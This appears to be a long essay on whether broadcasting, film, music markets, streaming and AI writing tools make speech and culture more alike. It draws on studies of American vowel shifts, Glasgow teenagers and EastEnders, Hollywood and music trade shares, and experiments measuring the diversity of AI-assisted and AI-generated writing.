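Labov's best-known example was the Northern Cities Shift, a change in the vowels of Chicago, Detroit, Cleveland, Buffalo and other cities near the Great Lakes. Vowels differ mainly in how high and how far forward the tongue is. Speakers there began to say the vowel of "fat" with the tongue higher and further forward. The vowel of "knot" then moved forward, towards the position "fat" had left, and the vowel of "bawdy" moved towards the old position of "knot". Three more vowels followed. Linguists call this a chain shift because each movement is connected to the others.

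Preston (2005), in *Belle's Body Just Caught the Fit Gnat*, made up a sentence that contains all six vowels. When a speaker from Michigan says "Bill's bawdy jest cut the fat knot", an outsider hears the title of the paper. The table lists the vowels in the order they moved, with the results of a listening test Preston gave to 152 people aged 15 to 30 in Michigan.

| Vowel in | May sound like | Correctly identified |
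|---|---|---|
| fat | fit | 85% |
| knot | gnat | 83% |
| bawdy | body | 42% |
| jest | just | 69% |
| cut | caught | 80% |
| Bill | Belle | 42% |

Labov's team used the second formant, a resonance of the voice that rises as the tongue moves forward, to measure how far the shift had gone. For a speaker in Mason City, Iowa, outside the area of the shift, it was 1,821 hertz in words like "bet" and 1,403 in words like "hot", a gap of 418. For a speaker in Kenosha, Wisconsin, the figures were 1,786 and 1,763, a gap of 23. Of the 54 people the team had analysed in the Great Lakes region, 47 had a gap below 375.

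The shift had a sharp southern edge, close to a much older boundary that early settlers had largely established between regional vocabularies. A new difference in pronunciation had grown up along this line even though people on both sides had watched the same three networks for decades.

Labov also tested whether people from one city could understand another city's vowels. In a talk reported by Times Higher Education, he said that up to 40 per cent of white Philadelphians did not understand isolated words spoken in an advanced form of the Chicago accent. Labov and his colleague Sharon Ash found that people recognised advanced forms of their own city's accent better than outsiders did. But in an earlier test by Ash, even Chicagoans correctly identified fewer than half of the most strongly shifted Chicago vowels in words like "bawdy" and "jest".

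Preston got similar results within Michigan. Young white people from the cities in the south-east of the state, where the shift was strongest, did best. Most mistakes followed the old system, with listeners hearing the new vowel of "hot" as the vowel of "hat", although their own "hat" vowel had already moved. Listeners correctly identified vowels outside the shift, as in "boat" and "beet", at least 96 per cent of the time.

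These tests exaggerate how hard it is to understand speakers in ordinary conversation. Preston chose words from speakers with extreme vowels, and every likely mishearing was another real word. In a 1995 study with a wider range of speakers, mostly from southern Michigan, listeners identified five of the six vowels more than 90 per cent of the time, though these listeners had some training in phonetics. The tests still show that the cities' accents differed enough to matter after nearly half a century of television.

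Black Americans mostly took no part in these regional changes, and Labov thought segregation might be the reason. According to the publisher's summary of his 2012 book, quoted in Language Log's *Are local accents doomed?* (2026), the home dialect of most Black Americans was growing less like the speech of white people in the same cities, while remaining very similar across the country. Speech differences between groups within cities were therefore growing, much as Gans's taste cultures could divide every city in the same way.

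### Georgia before and after 1965

Several of the accents Labov described have since retreated, which complicates his conclusion. The most detailed evidence comes from *Boomer Peak or Gen X Cliff?* (Renwick, Stanley and colleagues, 2023), which measured the vowels of 135 white people from Georgia born between 1887 and 2003.

In a strong Southern accent, "prize" sounds close to "prahz", because the tongue hardly moves during the vowel. The vowel of "bait" starts lower and further back than elsewhere, and the vowel of "bet" starts higher and further forward, so the two can swap starting points. Many younger Americans and Canadians instead pronounce "bot" and "bought" alike or nearly so, and their vowels in "bat" and "bet" have moved down and back, the opposite of the Southern movement.

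The team used software to locate each vowel in the recordings and measure it at five points, since Southern vowels can differ in how their sound changes as well as in how they start. They then compared speakers by year of birth. This method assumes that adults largely keep the accent of their youth, so a recording of a 70-year-old preserves something of how people spoke half a century earlier.

| Generation | Born | Broadcasting in childhood | Southern vowels |
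|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 1925–42 | Network radio | Strong, with "bet" at its most Southern |
| Baby boomers | 1943–64 | Network television from the 1950s | Strong, with "bait" at its most Southern |
| Generation X | 1965–82 | Network television, then cable | Retreating quickly |
| Millennials and Generation Z | 1983–2003 | Cable, then the internet | Largely replaced by the newer system |

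Most features of the Southern accent were already in place among people born early in the twentieth century, and the swap of the vowels in "bait" and "bet" grew stronger until the baby boomers. The accent then dropped off with Generation X. Renwick and colleagues therefore call the change a cliff, rather than a return to normal after a temporary peak among boomers, the other possibility raised in their paper's title.

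One weakness is the small number of older speakers. Only 39 of the study's 135 speakers were born between 1887 and 1983, and the other 96 were university students born from 1994 onwards. The students' education might also have weakened their accents, but the pattern was much the same when Renwick and colleagues compared them only with older people who had been to college.

Migration is the leading explanation. Few people moved to Georgia before the Second World War, so children there grew up mainly among other Georgians. Arrivals from other states increased in the 1960s, especially around Atlanta, and by the 1980s Georgia was one of the most popular destinations in the country. Children born after 1965 therefore had many more classmates without a Southern accent. Renwick and colleagues think the low reputation of Southern speech probably contributed too, but say their mixed collection of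 recordings cannot establish the cause.

The timing of the Southern accent's decline fits poorly with the theory that television erased it. Boomers were the first generation to grow up with television, when three networks had almost the entire audience, and their accents were at least as Southern as their parents'. The accent had also strengthened during the radio age. If hearing national speech at home had been enough to change how children talked, the decline should have begun about twenty years earlier. It began with a generation that grew up during large-scale migration, although this generation watched television too.

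Other regional accents also weakened, including some in places with a different history of migration. *Movement, Economy, Orientation* (Stanley, Nesbitt and Renwick, 2024) lists reversals or declines in Philadelphia, Cincinnati, Michigan and Raleigh, North Carolina. The Northern Cities Shift was fading among young people in Lansing, Michigan, where the change also came between the boomers and Generation X. In eastern New England, saying "cah" for "car" declined steadily through the century and had disappeared among people born in the mid-1970s.

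Newcomers to Atlanta cannot explain a change in Michigan at about the same time, so there may also have been a national cause. Nesbitt considers television a possible influence, along with greater geographic and economic mobility. Television might have worked indirectly, by teaching viewers which accents other people looked down on. Annie Joy Williams, a writer from Tennessee whose essay Language Log discusses, remembers people laughing at the rural fools on television. But she decided at 15 to lose her accent, after a hotel porter in New York laughed at the way she and her mother spoke.

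Labov could still have been right about the adults he recorded in the 1990s, because the youngest speakers were only beginning to turn away from their parents' accents. He still argued in 2012 that the cities were growing apart. Evidence about people born since 1965 now suggests the opposite for several regions, at least among white speakers. But a country can lose an old accent without sounding the same everywhere. In a comment on Language Log, Jarek Weckwerth described how accents in England are becoming more alike within large regions such as the South-East, while differences between the regions remain and new accents appear in London.

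### *EastEnders* in Glasgow

The evidence that television can affect pronunciation comes mainly from Glasgow. Working-class teenagers there had begun to use two features associated with London. They said "fink" for "think" and replaced the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel, so that "milk" sounded roughly like "miwk". Similar changes had appeared in other British cities among young people who seldom met Londoners. Linguists wondered whether *EastEnders* was contributing to the changes. The soap opera, set in working-class London, began in 1985 and drew about 18 million viewers an episode at its height.

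For *Television can also be a factor in language change* (2013), Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues studied 36 adolescents aged 11 to 16 and 12 adults from one inner-city district. They recorded each person reading a list of words and talking with a friend, and asked in detail about their social lives, travel, relatives and television habits. Stuart-Smith reports in *Some data on television as a factor in accent change* (2007) that in conversation the adolescents used "f" for "th" between 22 and 55 per cent of the time, depending on their age and sex, and the adults 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

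Both features were more common among adolescents strongly attached to *EastEnders*. When reading aloud, those who named it as their favourite programme had about 2.4 times the odds of saying "f" for "th", after the researchers allowed for other influences. If otherwise similar adolescents had a 50 per cent chance of saying "fink", those who favoured *EastEnders* would have a chance of about 71 per cent. The link was weaker in conversation, where adolescents whose favourite television character came from *EastEnders* had odds about 1.4 times as high.

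Adolescents who saw or talked to relatives in England were also more likely to use the London features when reading, though the researchers found no clear link in conversation after allowing for other influences. Local social life had a stronger effect. Teenagers who disliked school or altered their uniforms used the new pronunciations more, because in Glasgow these suggested a tough, streetwise person rather than a Londoner. The position of the sound in the word had the strongest effect.

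Watching a lot of television had a different effect from being attached to one programme. In several of the analyses, adolescents who watched more television in general used the London features less. Television habits alone accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the use of "f" for "th". Stuart-Smith, quoted by Medical Xpress (2013), said that the media had less influence than "actual social interaction".

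The researchers found several reasons to reject the idea that the teenagers were copying the actors. They showed boys a picture of a leading *EastEnders* actor and asked them to say some words in his accent. The boys knew that he sounded different, and one described it as a "sore throat accent", but they did not systematically produce the London features. They had just as much difficulty when they acted out a role straight after watching a clip. Stuart-Smith (2017), in *Bridging the gap(s)*, adds that the adolescents used the features more than the characters did, and in different parts of words.

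Glasgow adolescents who watched *EastEnders* tended to like a recording of a London accent less. Their vowels, which make up much of what listeners recognise as an accent, had no link with television. They also kept local pronunciations such as "hink" for "think", which they used in 35 to 61 per cent of cases in conversation. The London "f" was most common at the end of words like "tooth", where the local "h" cannot occur, so the new sound filled gaps in the local system without replacing it.

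The study reports only correlations among 48 people, and teenagers who like *EastEnders* might share some other trait that also affects their speech. For a third London feature, "v" for the "th" in "brother", the link with television disappeared when Stuart-Smith left out one exceptionally innovative boy. Occasional examples of these pronunciations had also turned up in Glasgow since the 1950s, so *EastEnders* could at most have accelerated changes already under way.

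### Hearing an accent and adopting it

Conversation gives people a reason and an opportunity to change how they speak. Two people talking often adjust to each other without noticing, and linguists think that many such adjustments can eventually change an accent. Television viewers hear a newsreader every evening but never have to answer. "You don't really talk back to your TV," Guy Bailey, an expert on Southern speech, told the Los Angeles Times.

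Appalachian migrants arrived in Michigan from Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia with Southern accents and met strong prejudice against "hillbilly" speech. According to Preston, their grandchildren dropped the family accent entirely and took up the local vowels. They could have learned little of this from national television because, as Labov noted, the new city dialects were not heard on the air, at least at first. The grandchildren must have learned these vowels mainly from the people around them, as Breton conscripts had learned French by having to use it.

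Broadcasting may influence speech more when people already have a strong reason to prefer the forms they hear. In Brazil, researchers have found that people who follow television serials use standard verb forms more often. This is a correlation, and it concerns grammar, which schools also teach.

Words spread more easily than accents. The linguists who disagreed over whether American speech was becoming uniform all accepted that television could spread catchwords and jargon. People can pick up a new word after hearing it once or twice and use it deliberately without changing the rest of their speech. A vowel shift changes how they pronounce thousands of words, usually without their noticing. Wording is therefore easier to standardise than pronunciation, and AI writing tools can affect it directly.

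Labov's observations in 1997 fit this distinction. Regional words were disappearing while the vowels of different cities were becoming less alike, so a Chicagoan and a Philadelphian were probably more likely than their grandparents to use the same word for something, but less likely to pronounce it the same way.

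## American films, programmes and songs abroad

Foreign programmes take up time that people could give to local performers, even if they don't change how people speak. The American folklorist Alan Lomax argued in *Appeal for Cultural Equity* (1972) that musicians all over the world were losing their audiences in this way, and he called the result a cultural "grey-out". He wrote that an over-centralised system of electronic communication was "imposing a few standardized, mass-produced and cheapened cultures everywhere". In his account, music companies in a few cities promoted their stars over channels they controlled, while local musicians lost their work and folk songs, rituals and festivals died out.

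Lomax did not think that contact between cultures destroys them, since the richest had usually developed where cultures met. He thought it mattered whether local musicians could reach a local audience. In the 1920s a radio station in Nashville, Tennessee, began playing music from the nearby Appalachians between advertisements. Listeners bought the advertised products so eagerly that other Southern stations hired local musicians too, and a vigorous modern style grew out of the old one.

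He thought national broadcasters could do as much harm as foreign companies. Almost every valley in Italy had its own style of song, and the national network was drowning them out with music from the big cities. He proposed giving each local culture its own airtime and a place in schools. Like Adorno and Horkheimer, he did not blame the technology itself. He gave no figures for how many traditions had disappeared, or how fast.

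The related charge of cultural imperialism is that rich countries, above all the United States, use their films, programmes and songs to spread their values and create demand for their goods. Critics such as the American media scholar Herbert Schiller developed it from the late 1960s. Trade figures can test whether these countries sell more abroad, but not whether they change how people there think.

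### Hollywood's share of foreign cinemas

In the first decade of the twentieth century, European companies supplied at least half of the films shown in the United States. Bakker found that their share had dropped to about a fifth by the early 1910s and to almost nothing by the middle of the decade, when the war kept them from competing on quality. By the 1920s the trade ran the other way, from the United States to Europe. The table's figures up to 1930 are Bakker's. The 2001 figure comes from *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010), a study mainly of music, and the latest comes from the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026).

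| Market | Year | American share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1926 | 80% | Films |
| France | 1929 | 50% | Films |
| Britain | 1927 | 80% | Films released |
| Britain | 1930 | 70% | Films released |
| 15 countries of the European Union | 2001 | 64% | Revenue |
| Europe | 2025 | 62% | Tickets |

A count of films gives a failure the same weight as a hit, so the early and late figures are not directly comparable. Hollywood still has at least half the market in every row. Its losses in the late 1920s followed laws that limited foreign films. British films rose from 5 to 20 per cent of releases between 1927 and 1930, exactly as a quota act required. In France the American share fell to about 40 per cent for a time in the 1930s, then settled between 50 and 60 per cent.

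Sound gave European producers some protection at home, where their films were in the local language, but it made those films harder to sell abroad. In France, local films gained mostly at the expense of other European films and less at the expense of American ones.

A film costs the same to make however many people see it, so a large home market helps an exporter. Suppose a successful film reaches a tenth of the home population and earns a dollar from each viewer. A producer in a country of 200 million people can spend $20 million and recover it all at home, while a producer in a country of 10 million can spend only $1 million. Almost everything the larger producer then earns abroad is profit, and audiences in a third country can see the $20 million film for the same price as the $1 million one.

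Foreign cinemas also took less risk with a film that had already opened in its own country. Bakker found correlations of 0.60 to 0.95 between domestic and foreign revenue for whole sets of films. The Hollywood studios had their own distributors abroad and sold cinemas large packages of films, some not yet made. Meanwhile, war and then trade barriers had split Europe into small markets. The gap between European and American films was still large in 1997, when the average film from the European Union cost about €500,000 and reached 150,000 people. The average American film cost thirty times as much and reached seventy times as many people.

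If audiences everywhere prefer the more lavish film, the biggest spender can win every market, but extra spending may not win over people who prefer their own language, humour or stars. Other countries with large home markets can also pay for expensive films. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, national films sold 90 per cent of cinema tickets in India, 76 per cent in Japan and 74 per cent in China in 2025. That year the Chinese film *Ne Zha 2* became the first from outside the American studios to top the world's box office.

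American films' share of tickets worldwide fell from 63 per cent in 2019 to 52 per cent in 2025. Only a little of this fall came from the steeper drop in cinema-going in North America, which the totals include. Attendance there was 38 per cent below its pre-pandemic average, compared with about a quarter below elsewhere, according to regional figures in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *FOCUS 2026 World Film Market Trends* (2026). Even if every North American ticket was for an American film, Hollywood's share in the rest of the world dropped from about 55 per cent to 43 per cent.

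### Popular songs in 22 countries

Recording a song costs far less than making a film, so performers from small countries should have a better chance in music. Ferreira and Waldfogel studied this using pop charts from 22 countries that made up about 98 per cent of the world market for recorded music in 2003. The charts cover 1960 to 2007 and contain about 1.2 million entries by more than 23,000 artists, although data for several countries, including Japan and Spain, begin only after 2000.

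Charts rank songs without giving sales, so Ferreira and Waldfogel assumed that the song at number five sold a fifth as much as the number one, and so on down the list. They assigned each artist to the country where the artist had made their first record, if this was known. Rihanna, who was born in Barbados, therefore counts as American. The results were the same when they used country of origin instead.

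As a benchmark, they imagined a world in which everyone has the same tastes and trade costs nothing. Each country's artists would then have the same share of sales everywhere:

sales of country i's artists in country j ÷ all music sales in country j = income of country i ÷ income of all countries

If Sweden has 1 per cent of total income, Swedish artists would have 1 per cent of sales in Brazil, in Japan and in Sweden. The actual figures for 2003 to 2007 include these:

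| Country | Share of the 22 countries' income | Share of music sold across borders | Local artists' share at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.6% | 48.0% | 89.9% |
| Japan | 11.9% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Germany | 7.7% | 2.9% | 34.2% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| France | 5.7% | 1.5% | 48.1% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 7.7% | 31.2% |
| Sweden | 0.9% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| Denmark | 0.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |

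Ferreira and Waldfogel conclude that countries' shares of the music trade roughly follow their national incomes, and that fears of American domination in music are misplaced. The American share was 1.2 times the country's share of income, compared with 1.9 times for Britain, 2.2 for Canada and 3.2 for Sweden.

Sales were only roughly proportional to the size of each country's economy. French artists sold about a quarter of what that benchmark predicts, and Japanese artists sold almost nothing abroad, though the sample includes no other Asian country where they might have been popular. Proportionality is also an odd test of domination, because a country with a very large economy can sell only its proportional share and still dominate other markets. American songs made up more than 40 per cent of imports in 16 of the 22 countries, and more than 80 per cent in Canada and Australia.

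The last column of the table departs furthest from the benchmark, because people everywhere bought far more of their own country's music than its size predicts. Some of this is simply due to distance and language. To separate these influences, Ferreira and Waldfogel used a gravity equation, a standard tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries:

ln(salesᵢⱼ) = α ln(distanceᵢⱼ) + β(same language) + δ(home) + μᵢ + μⱼ

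Here salesᵢⱼ is what country i's artists sell in country j. "Same language" and "home" equal 1 if true and 0 if not. The two μ terms control for market size by accounting for how much country i sells and country j buys overall. The coefficient δ measures home bias, which is consumers' preference for works from their own country beyond what market size, distance and language predict.

Between 2003 and 2007, countries twice as far apart traded about a quarter less music, and countries with a common language traded about 2.7 times as much as those without one. Home bias was much stronger, with local artists selling about 13 times as much as comparable foreign ones.

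This multiple depends on the distance one assigns to music sold within a country. Ferreira and Waldfogel preferred half the distance to the nearest other country in the sample. A fixed 100 kilometres reduces the multiple to about 8, and 500 kilometres raises it to about 16. If domestic music travels only one kilometre, there is no clear home bias at all. The exact size therefore means little, but the changes over time are more reliable, because the same rule applies to every decade:

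| Period | Local artists' sales compared with similar foreign artists' |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 7 times |
| 1970s | 3 times |
| 1980s | 3 times |
| 1990s | 6 times |
| 2000 to 2007 | 13 times |

National music charts grew more alike for about twenty-five years. Worldwide, domestic artists' share of sales fell from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s, when it was below half and British acts were selling extremely well abroad. The number of different artists per chart place also fell. Both trends then reversed, and by 2007 the domestic share was almost 70 per cent. Americans buying American music made up about half of that share, but domestic shares also rose in Sweden, France and Brazil.

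### Radio quotas

Several governments had tried to bring about such a recovery. Canada has required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music since 1971, and the share is now 35 per cent. France has required 40 per cent French music since 1996, and Australia and New Zealand also have quotas. In the trade negotiations of 1993, France also insisted on an exception for films and broadcasting. Its culture minister, Jacques Toubon, said that "we must not let our souls be asphyxiated".

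Ferreira and Waldfogel compared local artists' share of sales under different quotas, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. A 40 per cent quota was associated with a rise of about 80 per cent in that share, enough to take it from 30 per cent to 54. As a check, they repeated the analysis with shares from five years earlier, which a later quota could not have affected. The link with quotas almost disappeared, as expected if quotas had caused the rise. The link with internet use remained, so the internet probably did not cause the rise associated with it.

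Quotas can explain only some of the recovery, since just four of the 22 countries had them and domestic music also gained in Sweden and Brazil. Some charts count radio play as well as sales, so a quota could raise a song's chart position without increasing its sales. But French music also gained ground in Belgium, where the French quota did not apply, so people evidently wanted some of the music it had promoted.

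The music channel MTV may also have affected home bias. It began in 1981 as a single American channel, and from 1987 the company launched regional and national versions that played some local music. The timing fits the fall and rise of home bias, but the estimates for these channels are too imprecise to confirm an effect.

### Danish songs in Denmark

This recovery continued in some European countries as worldwide streaming services such as Spotify spread. Page and Dalla Riva (2023), in *‘Glocalisation’ of Music Streaming within and across Europe*, compared the ten biggest songs in each of ten European countries in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Polish artists' share of the Polish list rose from 10 to 70 per cent and Italian artists' share in Italy from 30 to 70, while Irish artists had none of Ireland's top ten in any of those years. In the Netherlands the local share rose from 10 per cent to 60 and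 then fell to 30, because a list of ten can change a lot when a few popular artists release nothing. Local shares were smaller in the top 100 than in the top 10, so many of the songs ranked below the local hits were foreign, and many of those were American.

The Economist's *Forget the World Cup. Culture is becoming more fragmented* (2026) reports that five of Denmark's top 20 songs were in Danish in 2019 and 18 were in 2025. Cowen quoted the figure in Marginal Revolution's *Music markets remain deglobalized* as an echo of his own earlier book. The Economist does not say who counted the Danish songs, but it credits its figures for Sweden and Norway to Will Page, formerly Spotify's chief economist. He found that, over the same period, songs in Swedish rose from 29 to 55 per cent of streams from Sweden's top 20, and that the figure for Norway rose from 13 to 38 per cent.

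The Danish count is by language, so it leaves out Danes who sing in English. Ferreira and Waldfogel estimate that Danish artists already had 45 per cent of sales in Denmark between 2003 and 2007, so some of the recent rise may come from Danes switching from English to Danish. Page and Dalla Riva describe such a change in Sweden, where many local hits of 2012 had English lyrics and those of 2022 were in Swedish.

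Streaming probably helped local music by lowering its costs. The expense of pressing and shipping CDs favoured songs that could sell in many countries, whereas a streaming service can profitably offer a song that appeals only to Danes. Streaming also lets listeners choose more for themselves. In 2023 only four of the 100 songs played most on German radio were German, compared with 44 of the 100 most streamed. German stations had apparently been playing more foreign music than their listeners would have chosen, so a quota would have corrected the stations' choices more than the public's taste.

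Small countries that share a language with a larger one have not seen the same revival. Songs from other English-speaking countries dominate the charts in Ireland and Australia, and Brazilian songs dominate the charts in Portugal. The United States was still the largest exporter of music in 2025, according to Mixmag's *Music streams grew by almost 10% to 5.1 trillion in 2025* (2026).

Television is changing in the same direction, but more slowly because programmes cost more than songs. Netflix first tried to make series for the whole world, such as *Marco Polo*, about the Venetian traveller in Asia. They did poorly, and the company turned to works for particular countries, such as *1670*, a comedy set in seventeenth-century Poland. The Economist cites a data firm's estimate that local works rose from 28 to 39 per cent of viewing on Netflix and Amazon Prime in Spain between 2021 and 2025,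 and from 14 to 20 per cent in Britain. Even in Spain, most viewing was still foreign. In Australia, less than 4 per cent of Netflix viewing was local.

Another firm estimates that American series fell from 51 per cent of worldwide demand in 2022 to 42 per cent in 2025. Its measure combines viewing with searches and social media activity, so it is not a share of viewing time.

Online video seems to be even more local. Alexandre Goncalves and Yee Man Margaret Ng of the University of Illinois examined YouTube's lists of trending videos in 104 countries between 2022 and 2025. Three-quarters of the 726,627 videos appeared on only one country's list, and only three videos appeared on all 104 lists: an Apple product launch, a contest by the American video star MrBeast and a music video by the South Korean group Blackpink. But the earnings of the biggest singers, such as Taylor Swift, have risen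 faster than those of less popular ones. Audiences can therefore concentrate more on a few global stars while countries' tastes in everything else move apart.

### Watching *Dallas* in Jerusalem

Viewing figures count everyone who watches a programme as the audience of the same work. Katz and Liebes (1984) questioned this in the case of *Dallas*, a soap opera about a Texas oil family that was a hit in much of the world. They pointed out that critics who accuse such a programme of cultural imperialism assume that it has an American message, that viewers perceive the message, and that viewers in different cultures perceive it in the same way.

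The media scholars Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz tested these assumptions by showing an episode to about fifty small groups of friends, usually three couples, and recording their conversations afterwards. Each group in Israel consisted of Arabs, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from Russia, or members of a kibbutz (a collective farm). Ten groups in Los Angeles had a similar level of education. Liebes and Katz published their full results in *The Export of Meaning* (1990).

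*Culture and Narrative Style* describes one task in which groups retold the episode for someone who had not seen it. The Arab and Moroccan groups usually told the story in order. Americans and kibbutz members talked more about the characters and their motives. The Russians often passed over the plot and explained what they thought the producers wanted people to believe. In the episode, Sue Ellen, who had left her husband and taken their baby, went to live with her former lover and his father, but one Arab group remembered her going home to her own father.

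Viewers also used the programme to think about themselves, comparing the Texans' morals with their own and playfully trying out unfamiliar roles. They looked for manipulation and analysed the formula behind the plot. In *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, Liebes and Katz found that overseas viewers seemed more involved in the story than Americans. *Dallas* failed in Japan, however.

This is good evidence against the third assumption, because people who watched the same hour gave clearly different accounts of it. But much of the charge remains unanswered, since all the groups spent that hour watching a Texan family rather than characters from their own country, and a single conversation cannot reveal what years of viewing do. Foreign television can have lasting effects, perhaps even on people who interpret it in their own way. Disdier, Head and Mayer, as summarised by Ferreira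 and Waldfogel, found that its arrival in France led parents to choose fewer traditional saints' names and more characters' names, such as Dylan and Brenda.

### What the charts leave out

Eighteen Danish songs in a top 20 would not necessarily have reassured Lomax, who feared national pop music almost as much as foreign. If Italian hits replace the songs of an Italian valley, home bias rises but the valley loses its music. Charts list commercial recordings, so a harvest song that nobody ever sold can die out without affecting them. Ferreira and Waldfogel also had no charts from India, China or any African country. In India, streaming may be helping some smaller languages, since Hindi's share is falling as people listen to more songs in languages such as Malayalam and Odia.

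A local song may also follow a global style. Page and Dalla Riva note that the Polish artists who dominate Polish charts perform music of American origin, and that all six French songs in France's top ten for 2022 were rap. Ferreira and Waldfogel tried to check for such imitation, but they could find a genre for only 6.5 per cent of the French artists on French charts, mostly those known abroad. Listeners could thus be buying more songs from their own countries while songs across countries become more alike. But rap in Polish is not simply a copy of American rap, since performers can change what they borrow, as Dick Justice did with the minstrel show's song about the furniture man.

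Answering the question requires a description of how the songs sound. Lomax and his colleagues at Columbia University had devised one, called Cantometrics, in which trained listeners rate a recording on 37 scales, such as how far one singer leads the group, how well the voices blend, and how much the singers ornament the melody. The team rated more than 4,000 recordings from 350 cultures, and a computer sorted them into about ten regional traditions. The Global Jukebox, a public database that grew out of this work, now covers 5,776 traditional songs from 1,026 societies. Ratings like these measure how similar songs are, which charts do not. A researcher could rate Polish rap on the same scales to see whether it is closer to American rap or to older Polish songs.

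The Global Jukebox has fewer than six songs for the average society, a small sample given how much one people's songs can differ. Rzeszutek, Savage and Brown (2012) analysed 421 traditional songs from 16 Austronesian-speaking peoples and found that most of the variation lay within each people's songs rather than between peoples. Collectors also made most of the database's recordings decades ago, often while looking for the oldest songs, as Cecil Sharp had done in the Appalachians. The database is therefore only a starting point for measuring change. To find out how far the grey-out has gone, researchers would have to return to the same places, record what people sing now and rate it on the same scales.

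## Experiments on whether AI makes writing and pictures more alike

Researchers can test the effect of AI by giving an assistant to some writers and not others, an experiment they cannot run for twentieth-century radio. Most of these experiments use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. They usually test whether AI reduces collective diversity, meaning how much the works of many people differ from one another, as opposed to the quality or originality of each. Some well-known results come from models working without people, and these need separate treatment because people can reject or change what a model produces.

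### Why a model's answers might be narrow

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this favours common wording and ideas over rare ones. But prediction alone does not necessarily reduce variety. Suppose 100 people are asked for a metaphor about time. Forty choose a river, 20 choose a thief and the other 40 each choose something different. If a model gave answers in exactly these proportions, its answers would be as varied as the people's.

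Variety can disappear in later steps. Companies usually set a model to ignore the least likely continuations, which prevents nonsense but also removes some rare ideas. If the model in the example kept only the most likely 90 per cent of answers, it would lose ten of the forty unusual metaphors. Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers. If this training rewards whatever most raters like, the model might give everyone the river metaphor, although 60 of the 100 people would have written something else. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that training on ratings makes models more useful but less varied in style.

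There are also only a few models, so a metaphor that one of them uses often can reach millions of people, far more than the one classroom a teacher reaches. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) add in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* that companies increasingly train new models on the output of existing ones, which could pass on and strengthen the same habits.

### Better stories that are more alike

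Advice can improve every work in a group and still make the group less varied. Suppose four people write stories that fall at 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a scale from comic to tragic. The average difference between any two stories is 5.33 points. An AI then gives each writer advice that moves the story halfway to 5. The stories are now at 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the average difference has halved to 2.67. The scale measures tone, not quality, so every story could still be better, and each writer would have good reason to take the advice.

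The loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same target. If the advice had moved the first two stories halfway to 0 and the other two halfway to 10, they would have ended at 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the average difference would have risen to 6.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment that found both effects. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask for one three-sentence idea from AI, and a third could ask for up to five. The ideas came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

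Stories by writers who could ask AI for five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they were. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser had tested creativity beforehand by asking each writer for ten words as different from one another as possible. Among those who scored lowest, access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6 per cent.

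Doshi and Hauser compared the stories' content using software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the angle between them measures similarity, as it did for Sweeting's radio playlists. On a scale where 100 means the same direction, access to one idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, and access to five ideas made it 0.72 points more similar. The unaided stories' scores spanned only about 8 points, so these increases were around a tenth of the range, a much smaller change than in the invented example.

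Writers with AI help also produced stories about 5 per cent closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that they stuck to those starting points. But the task was very short, and the writers had no reason to differ from one another. A novelist who has to compete with other writers might discard an idea that anyone could get from a model.

### Models working alone

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

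Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of such answers. They found that the automatic judges used in training and testing matched people's opinions less well when people disagreed. This fits the idea that training on ratings pushes models towards a single standard of quality.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same question will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all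 pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the similarity therefore arose because the answers addressed the same question, but some real convergence remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors each about time. These were the most common:

| Time compared to | Share of 750 answers |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
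| A fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that offered only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, calculated with a slightly different formula from 1/H. These answers were very concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

People might have given similar answers, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

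Other studies do include human comparisons, and they generally find that people's ideas are more varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares human and AI ideas in five datasets and reports less variety among the AI ideas in every one, but the difference ranged from about 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations. People could therefore learn little about a particular task from a single figure for AI's effect.

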